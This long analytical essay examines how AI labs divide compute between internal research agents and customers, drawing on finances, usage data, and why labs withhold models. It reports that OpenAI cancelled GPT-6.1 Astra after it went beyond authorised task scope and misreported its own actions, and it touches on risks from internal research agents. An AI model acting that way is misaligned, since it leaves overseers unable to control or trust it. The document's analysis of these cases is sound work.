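Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI companies' disclosures, argue that investors can't judge Anthropic's spending on compute from its prospectus. Anthropic does not report how many tokens its models process for customers, its revenue and costs per token, or how much of the capacity it has ordered has arrived or is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly contrast this with the oil industry, where American regulators require producers to report how much they extract, the price they get and the average cost of a barrel, using common definitions.

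These gaps also make the split harder to measure. With token counts, outsiders could check whether customers' share of compute fell because Anthropic served them more efficiently or because it served them less than they wanted. Figures for idle capacity would show whether a high research share includes chips that nobody was using.

Strauss and O'Reilly also point out that Anthropic's accounting for computing is about to change. Anthropic used to buy computing mainly as a service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules treat these leases more like investments, with the cost spread over time. If Anthropic used leased chips mostly for research and rented ones mostly for customers, the accounting change could shift the reported split between research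 and customer spending even if the use of the chips stayed the same.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more direct record. Each lab would log the chip-hours used by every job, classify the job as research, internal inference, external inference or monitoring, and publish the totals. They think that with strong auditing the error could stay around 6%, even if labs tried to cheat. The log would separate labs' own use of models from customers' use, which financial accounts don't do.

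### What 13% of the chips could pay for

Labs pay for research compute mainly with profits from customers and money from investors. They can also borrow or get help from a supplier. For example, Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom backed a $63 billion chip deal for Anthropic. But lenders and suppliers expect a lab's customers or investors to pay in the end.

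Suppose a lab uses a share s of its compute to serve customers, and each dollar of that compute brings in r dollars of revenue. Revenue then covers r × s of its compute bill. The table applies this formula to the records above, first with the actual split and then with the customer share cut to 13%, which Dean forecasts for the end of 2027.

| Lab and period | Revenue per dollar of customer compute | Compute bill covered, actual split | Compute bill covered, customers at 13% |
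|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $2.06 | 54% | 27% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.49 | 80% | 19% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.67 | 66% | 22% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.46 | 182% | at least 71% |

A lab that gives customers 13% of its compute needs $7.70 of revenue for every dollar it spends on customer compute to cover its total compute bill, and more to pay its staff. On the 2025 figures, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have come close to that. By early 2026, Anthropic could have covered most of the bill, including 87% of it at the margin Palazzolo highlights.

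The table probably understates what a lab could earn, because a lab would cut its least profitable uses first. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, and each of those dollars brought in $2.90 of revenue. If OpenAI had dropped its free users and then cut service to paying ones until customers accounted for 13% of its compute spending, revenue would have covered 38% of that spending instead of 19%. It could also have raised prices as access became scarcer.

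However, a lab that restricts access may lose more customers than it meant to if rivals offer similar models. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

Sales through other companies' clouds would make it even harder for Anthropic to cut customers' share of its compute to 13%. These sales bring in 44% of its revenue. If they also use 44% of the compute that serves its customers, they take up 12 to 15% of its total compute. If Anthropic can't reassign those chips, it would have to end nearly all of its direct sales to reach 13%.

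### How long investors could cover the rest

OpenAI already depends on investors. In 2025 its compute alone cost $3.2 billion more than its revenue. After paying for inference, it had $4.3 billion of its revenue left, less than a third of the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimate it spent on research and development, including staff.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Even if revenue also tripled, to about $39 billion, it would not cover the compute. If 13% of the compute spending went to serving customers, and each of those dollars brought in as much revenue as in 2025, OpenAI would earn about $10 billion and need $40 billion from investors for compute alone. If it also stopped serving free users, investors would need to provide about $31 billion.

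Anthropic could last longer. At the third-quarter rate, its compute costs about $39 billion a year. Its other costs come to about $18 billion, going by the adjusted margin of 15% that Nolan reports, which leaves out share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations. If customers got 13% of the compute and still brought in $5.50 per dollar, revenue would fall from $68 billion a year to about $28 billion, and Anthropic would be short by

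$39 billion + $18 billion − $28 billion = $29 billion a year

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. That would cover the shortfall for about five years. Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. Selling them all would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough for another two years.

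That assumes its spending stays the same, but a lab would be unlikely to win a race that way. Epoch AI researcher Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If costs and revenue both grew at that rate, the shortfall would be $29 billion in the first year and $116 billion in the second, and the money would run out early in the third. A lab could therefore use its savings to pay for a race of a year or two, which may be all it expects to need. A longer race would require new investors or much higher revenue from the few chips still serving customers.

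Investors might be willing to pay if they expected automated research to make the company far more valuable, but they would have to judge this just as revenue fell by more than half. At Anthropic, they also couldn't force the company to change its plan, because the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Their main protection would be refusing to buy more shares.

### Ordering chips before demand is known

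Labs can't adjust their total compute quickly. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months before it needs the capacity, and much of the bill is then fixed. By November it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in its seven largest listed agreements.

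A forecasting error can therefore change the split even if the lab's priorities stay the same. Suppose a lab's customers use 10 units of compute today, and the lab expects them to need 40 by the time its new chips arrive. It orders enough chips to bring its total to 100 units, planning to use 60 for research. If demand only doubles, customers need 20 units and the lab has 20 to spare. It has to pay for those anyway, so it may as well give them to its researchers, which raises research's share from 60% to 80%. If demand grows sixfold, customers want 60 units, and the lab has to take 20 from research, turn away a third of the demand, or rent more chips at short notice.

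Anthropic has done at least two of these in 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because its capacity had not kept up with demand. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of short-term compute, the main reason for its operating loss.

Anthropic seems less willing to take chips from research. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of the Rao interview, describes compute that can move between model development, internal use and customers. But according to Podcast Digest, Rao also said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount for model development, even when this makes customers harder to serve. Podcast Digest infers that the usage limits were a deliberate choice to protect research, though a shortage would also explain them.

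If other labs have a similar minimum, forecasting errors will tend to favour research. Research gets the spare chips when demand falls short of the forecast, and customers bear much of the shortage when demand exceeds it. One disappointing year of sales could therefore make research's share of computing power jump in 2027, even if research agents had become no more useful.

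## How much labs use their own models for research

Company accounts don't separate the chips that run research agents from other research chips. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released figures about how they use AI in their own research. These figures variously measure the share of research work done by agents, the computing power the agents use, and how much faster research has become. Only the figures on computing power are direct evidence of whether agents will use more of it than customers, and the labs release very few of them.

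### OpenAI's employees and its customers

The most detailed usage data are for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. Given a task, it can read files, run programs and edit documents until the task is done. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how three groups use Codex and ChatGPT: individuals on free or personal plans, people whose employers have a business plan, and OpenAI's own workers. The researchers, from OpenAI and three American universities, used automated classifiers to sort requests by type and difficulty, so they didn't have to read users' messages.

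| June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Johnston and colleagues counted only the output tokens (the text a model generates) that OpenAI's workers generated with Codex or ChatGPT. Codex accounted for 99.8% of them, which doesn't mean that agents do 99.8% of the work at OpenAI or that employees use most of its computing power. The figure is also weighted toward the heaviest users. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the same research, the average worker generates a little over 85% of their output tokens with Codex.

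At OpenAI, use per person has grown fastest in research. By June 2026, the median user in the research department generated 56 times as many output tokens as in November 2025. The increase was 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

None of this shows whether employees or customers use more tokens in total. Johnston and colleagues report shares within each group and growth relative to a starting value of 1, but no absolute volumes. A 56-fold increase could take a researcher from a thousand tokens a day to 56,000, or from a million to 56 million. The typical OpenAI worker uses agents much more intensively than the typical customer, but OpenAI has far more customers than workers.

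Even total token counts wouldn't be enough to work out how much computing power was used, because the amount per output token depends on which model produced it and how much text the model read first. Employee use also includes work unrelated to research, such as a contract that Codex drafts for OpenAI's lawyers.

### What the heaviest users cost

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) ranks members of the company's research organisation by how much they use coding agents. In mid-August, the median member used more than $600 of inference a day, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Several news outlets reported the $7,000 figure in September 2026, including ITPro in *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

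These are the prices an outside customer would pay for the same tokens through the API. OpenAI doesn't pay them for its own use. It also counts people who build research infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

The figures allow a rough upper bound on how much of OpenAI's compute goes to research agents. Suppose 1,000 people each used $7,000 a day, every day of the year:

1,000 × $7,000 × 365 = $2.6 billion

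That is about 5% of the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026.

The headcount is an assumption, since OpenAI's post doesn't give the size of its research organisation. With 2,000 people, the upper bound would be 10% of the compute budget. The $7,000 a day is well above typical use, since nine out of ten people in the ranking use less. OpenAI's figures also imply a minimum. If the lower half of the 1,000 used nothing, the next 400 used $600 a day and the top 100 used $7,000 a day, the total would be about $340 million a year, or 0.7% of the compute budget.

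API prices are also higher than the cost of running the models. In 2025, OpenAI earned about $2.90 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference for paying users. If the same ratio applies here, tokens priced at $2.6 billion would cost OpenAI about $0.9 billion to produce, less than 2% of its compute budget. In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, research agents use 4% of the leading lab's compute in 2026.

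The $7,000 a day figure marks only where the top tenth begins, so the average researcher could be using more. But for the average across 1,000 people to exceed $7,000, the top hundred would have to use at least $39,000 a day each, even if everyone below them used as much as their place in the ranking allows. That means about a hundred people at OpenAI would have to use agents almost as heavily as the OpenAI engineer described in daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, who ran about a hundred Codex agents for 30 days at $43,000 a day.

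Steinberger's agents processed 603 billion tokens in the month, or about 20 billion a day. That is 1% of what Dean estimated all of OpenAI's customers used per day in 2024. The bill was $1.3 million but would have been about $300,000 without a "fast mode" setting, so a dollar figure at API prices is a poor guide to the number of tokens used.

OpenAI says its data cover most, but not all, of its researchers' use of agents. The data might miss agents that run without anyone starting them, and these may become more important as research is automated further.

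The bound describes August 2026, and use is growing quickly. According to Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenAI's figures, the median researcher used $14 a day in late March, so median use grew about 40-fold in less than five months. Token use may have grown even faster, because prices fell. A token price index cited by ITPro fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September.

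If customers get about half of OpenAI's compute in 2026, as they did in 2025, serving them will cost around $25 billion. Research agents that cost $0.9 billion to run would need about 28 times as much compute to match that. A 40-fold increase was possible in a few months because the median researcher had barely been using agents before. A further 28-fold increase would require half of the company's current chips, so OpenAI would have to take them from customers or experiments, or wait for new data centres.

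### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic publishes more about the work its models do. It reports in its October prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September 2026. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic put the share at more than 80% in May.

Writing code is only one part of research, and a person may still have decided what the code should do, so in September Anthropic published a broader measure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the main result, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the method.

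Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people at the company do these tasks and how much AI contributes. Separate copies of Claude used the findings to rate each task on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and leadership to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

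By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

An obvious weakness of the ratings is that Claude judged its own contribution. Separate graders help only if they have different biases, and similar models may well have the same ones. The increase since February is probably more reliable than the level, provided any bias in the grading was the same both times. The sample is also likely to miss tasks that leave few written traces, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop a bad idea. If people do most of those tasks, 26% is too high.

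OpenAI measures its agents' work by the hours they run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

However, an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI found that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for very little of the text that agents wrote. Most of the growth was in writing code, technical help and monitoring training runs.

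Decrypt reported in October 2026 that, according to Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A lab can therefore truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code even if AI only occasionally works without human guidance.

### How much faster research has become

Speed is the hardest of these quantities to measure, because nobody can observe how quickly the same lab would have progressed without AI. One approach is to survey staff, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that in its own earlier research it had struggled to get accurate answers to similar surveys.

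Another approach starts from how much the researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this number in several standard economic models of how coding contributes to a researcher's output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models imply that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. The true effect is smaller if agents write longer code for the same purpose, which seems quite possible. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

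Progress also speeds up less than output per researcher does, because a lab's researchers share a limited number of chips for experiments. This may be why Anthropic's own estimate was lower. The company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

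The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, instead of at how much its researchers produced. It had about eleven weeks of internal data and also interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, which led the AI 2027 team to revise its dates. The estimate applies to "well specified tasks", so progress on vaguer work may have been slower.

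METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI, so its estimate is compatible with Anthropic's claim in August. Outsiders can't check the reasoning in detail because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

By contrast, Google DeepMind found in October no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its code. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

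A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI much more credit. In an interview, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He seems to have meant something weaker than Anthropic's definition, in which an AI system designs its successor fully autonomously. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), AI helps DeepMind's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find errors, and Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

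The two statements are partly compatible. AI may have contributed even if the rate of progress stayed steady, because progress might otherwise have slowed as good ideas became harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster release schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. These offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a lab can release more versions of a model without its best model improving any faster. But the statements seem to conflict about why the Gemini 4 models were so good. The October report deserves more weight because it used a measured trend and went against the impression AI companies usually like to give, though a speed-up could have begun afterwards.

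### Why agents can do most of the work on few chips

At OpenAI, agents ran for three times as many hours as people worked but probably used less than 5% of the company's compute. This is possible because running an agent takes far fewer chips than running the experiments it works on.

OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and spent a little under half of its compute budget on research. If it had 1,000 researchers, each one's share of the research compute would be about 800 chips. The median researcher's agents use $600 a day at API prices, which would cost OpenAI about $200, enough to run four chips all day at around $2 per chip per hour. By the same calculation, the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile use about 50 chips. Agents therefore take up only about half a percent of the median researcher's share and about 6% of the share at the 90th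 percentile.

Results from Anthropic also suggest that agents are cheap to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a research project in which nine Claude agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. A researcher at the 90th percentile of usage at OpenAI uses $18,000 of computing power in under three days.

An invented project shows how work, compute and speed can come apart. Suppose a researcher spends 60 hours designing and programming an experiment, which then runs on 100 chips for 40 hours. The project takes 100 hours and 4,000 chip-hours. Now suppose that agents can do the researcher's work four times as fast, using four chips while they do it:

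| Change | Work that agents do | Agents' share of compute | Speed of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over 80% of the researcher's work | 80% | 1.2% | 1.6 times |
| Agents take over all of it | 100% | 1.5% | 1.8 times |
| Agents take over 80%, use ten times as many chips, and find an experiment half as long | 80% | 19% | 2.3 times |

When agents go from doing 80% of the work to doing all of it, their share of compute barely changes. It rises sharply only in the last row, where the lab lets them think much more to save on experiments. The project in that row is also the fastest, even though a person still does a fifth of the work. If labs want agents to use more compute than customers, it will probably be because more thinking keeps saving on experiments and speeding up projects, not because agents have taken over the remaining human tasks.

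The project speeds up only modestly because the experiment takes 40 hours no matter how quickly the agents write the code. Unless the agents find a shorter experiment, the project can't become more than 2.5 times as fast.

Reports about how much compute agents control can be misleading here, because that compute includes the chips used for the agents' experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, for example, reports that agents already control part of the computing power DeepMind uses to develop Gemini.

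Anthropic's figure for AI-driven research and development, roughly 8% of its total compute, looks high next to OpenAI's. At the third-quarter spending rate that You calculates, 8% would be about $3 billion a year. That is more than three times the $0.9 billion that OpenAI's agents would cost if all 1,000 researchers used them as heavily as those at the 90th percentile. Anthropic's researchers may rely on agents much more, or OpenAI may have far more than 1,000 researchers. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's figure includes the agents' experiments. If so, the 20% agent share calculated earlier is too high.

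A lab can quickly find other research uses for its chips, so a research agent that needs more of them has to compete with other experiments as well as with customers. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers moved chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

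## When labs keep their strongest models from customers

In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself because they speed up its research so much. This is one reason Dean expects customers' share of chips to fall. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back from customers in 2026, but most of the reasons labs might have for doing this don't depend on the model being more valuable inside the company.

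### Five reasons to wait

A lab may keep its strongest model from customers to gain a research advantage, as OpenBrain does. It may worry that customers will misuse the model, for example to break into computers. The model may have failed safety tests because it deceives people or ignores instructions. The lab may have too few chips to serve a large model to everyone. It may also fear distillation, in which rivals cheaply copy part of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers.

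These reasons lead to different expectations about the delay:

| Reason | What would end the delay | Internal use during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Research advantage | Rivals release something nearly as good, or the lab builds a better model | Continues, probably heavily |
| Misuse | Safeguards are ready, or similar models are available elsewhere | Continues |
| Failed safety tests | The lab fixes the model or replaces it | Should shrink, since employees face the same faults |
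| Scarce chips | New chips arrive, or the lab makes a cheaper version | Continues on the chips available |
| Copying | The lab can detect copying, or rivals catch up anyway | Continues |

A lab's stated reason for withholding a model isn't conclusive, because safety sounds better than commercial advantage. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain cites danger when it actually wants to focus on research. A lab's actions are better evidence, particularly whether it releases the model once the stated obstacle is gone and whether it also restricts its own researchers' access.

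### Mythos and the wait for safeguards

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. It gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and made the models generally available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave these dates in an October reply to a critic, which *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes.

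The timing fits Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, which was to prevent misuse. If Anthropic had mainly wanted a research advantage, finishing the safeguards would not have been a reason to start selling the models. Amodei also said that by waiting, Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In AI 2027, by contrast, keeping a model private helps the leading lab stay ahead.

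A shortage of chips may have contributed. Anthropic's paying customers were already running into usage limits in April, so the company would have struggled to offer everyone a large new model even with perfect safeguards.

The restriction applied to outsiders. The wait for safeguards against hacking gave Anthropic little reason to keep Mythos from its own researchers, because those safeguards mainly block dangerous requests from customers.

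Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, even though most customers couldn't use Mythos until June. A lab can therefore withhold its best model from customers for months without taking chips away from them, as long as its older models sell well.

Delaying a model's release to prevent misuse also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. According to Constantin, Anthropic said by October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos.

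Anthropic now has a way to sell a powerful model without waiting for safeguards that suit every customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Safeguards can still make the public version less useful. Amodei said Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point.

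### GPT-6.1 Astra and failed tests

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the authorised scope of a task, and the other whether it properly reported what it had done. OpenAI said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

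Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. Research agents need that ability, so OpenAI would have had a reason to keep the model for itself. But the faults that led to its cancellation also make an agent less useful inside a lab, because researchers have to check its work much more carefully if it goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did.

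The cancellation applied to the public release, so OpenAI's researchers may have kept using the model. OpenAI has sometimes restricted its own work for safety reasons. Jackson notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that the company had recently paused development of models over similar concerns. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models. A safety problem can therefore reduce the use of one model while barely changing how much compute goes to research.

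OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, only about a month after the planned launch of GPT-6.1.

### The models behind the mathematical results

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used internal models to produce major mathematical results in the autumn. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. Radar Digital reported in December that a team of DeepMind agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 had proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory.

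These results show that the labs were using models customers couldn't buy, but they don't show why. Labs routinely have a newer model than the ones they sell because they need time to finish training and testing it. An internal version may therefore just be the next product, and Google was already selling other versions of Gemini 4.

Proving theorems also isn't AI research. The chips that ran these models served neither customers nor research agents, so even a very large mathematics project wouldn't raise the agents' share of computing power.

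### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced several measures, including one that delays training, one that delays releases and one that limits Anthropic's own research.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values, and to protect its parameters from theft. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could be extended if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic's researchers have to wait for the model as well as its customers, so this isn't an example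 of a lab keeping a finished model to itself.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The pause is meant to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic gave essentially the same reason for Mythos, and the pause still allows internal use. Customers may not notice the pause for some time, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier.

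As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research intended to make models more capable. A lab that kept models private for a research advantage would want to use them for this research immediately.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those moves would set back a company trying to maximise its research lead. However, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks of the pretraining delay on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay set its work back by less than six weeks.

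Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the company to lose many customers over the delay.

### What a waiting period would achieve

Amodei also wants a law requiring a longer wait. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the period. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement before AI can build its successors without people.

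A wait costs a lab less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose research runs at speed v₁ with the old model and v₂ with the new one. During a wait of W days, the lab makes as much progress as the new model would have allowed in W × v₁/v₂ days. It therefore loses

W × (1 − v₁/v₂) days

If the new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, a 60-day wait sets the lab back about 5.5 days. If it doubles the speed, the wait sets the lab back 30 days. These delays add up over several generations of models, so the total can be longer than a single waiting period.

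The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately uses the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
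|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's medians, and the last is from Gould and Bostock. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain by pacing AI development.

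Even these estimates may be too high. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab might avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would make this harder. During a waiting period, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, the lab could keep training a new model but could use it internally only for safety testing. The rule would compare each checkpoint, a saved version of a model in training, with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up to a new waiting period.

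The delay to Anthropic's training has a much smaller estimated effect than any of these waits. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, and what it learns can still go into the next model. The estimate doesn't measure improvements in security and alignment, which Anthropic said were the purpose of the delay.

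None of these measures limits how much compute research agents use, because a lab can run as many copies of its previous model as it likes. But a waiting period weakens one argument for keeping a new model from customers. If the lab can't use the model for capabilities research for two or three months, it gives up less by selling access during that time. A cap on research compute would affect the split between research and customers more directly, because chips above the cap would be available to customers. Lifland considers such caps more promising than Amodei does.

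### Is the gap growing?

Labs rarely publish the date they began using a model internally, so it is difficult to tell whether the gap between internal use and public release is growing. The available examples are also hard to compare.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic took about four months to make Mythos generally available. OpenAI's researchers were using an Astra-class model by August 2026, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September. If these were the same model, the gap may have been only a few weeks, though internal use could have begun well before August.

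These dates don't show that the gap is growing. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and internal use may not start when training ends. The length of the gap also depends on whether partners count as the public. They had Mythos before June, so their wait was shorter than everyone else's.

The gap in ability between a lab's internal and public models could be growing even if the delay before release is not. METR estimates that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. If that's right, a model kept internal for four months in 2026 was about as far ahead of the public one as a model kept internal for eight months a year earlier.

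### Why releases keep coming

A lab can keep its best model from customers only until a competitor sells a better model than the one it offers them. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a lab with a three-month lead withholds its best model for six months, its customers could buy a better model elsewhere for about the last three months.

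The releases of autumn 2026 are consistent with this. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Google released its four Gemini 4 models over the next two months, and in November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. All three companies had reason to keep up because large customers can switch between them.

A much longer lead would weaken this pressure. The leading lab could gain one if automated research helps it more than its rivals, or if its models become harder to copy. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, and that those companies have started to fall behind as a result. But American labs would still compete with one another.

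Competition also doesn't force a release when the leading labs all face the same obstacle. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. If both need better safeguards before they can release their next models, neither will lose many customers to the other by waiting.

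Government could have a similar effect. Jackson argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Amodei proposes letting the government block both commercial releases and internal training or use when the risk to the public is unacceptable. If a government blocked only the releases, labs could keep using their strongest models for research without worrying that a rival would sell a better one.

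## What changes when customers see less of the use

When a lab uses a new model for weeks or months before selling it, customers can't complain about that model, refuse to pay for it or switch to a rival's. How much this matters depends on what the model does inside the lab and who else is watching it.

### How a research agent could cause harm

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues give the most detailed case for concern. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They assume that labs run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. This is almost certainly true, because a lab has to build a model before it can sell it. They also expect labs never to release some models. The evidence for that is weaker, since Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra within months.

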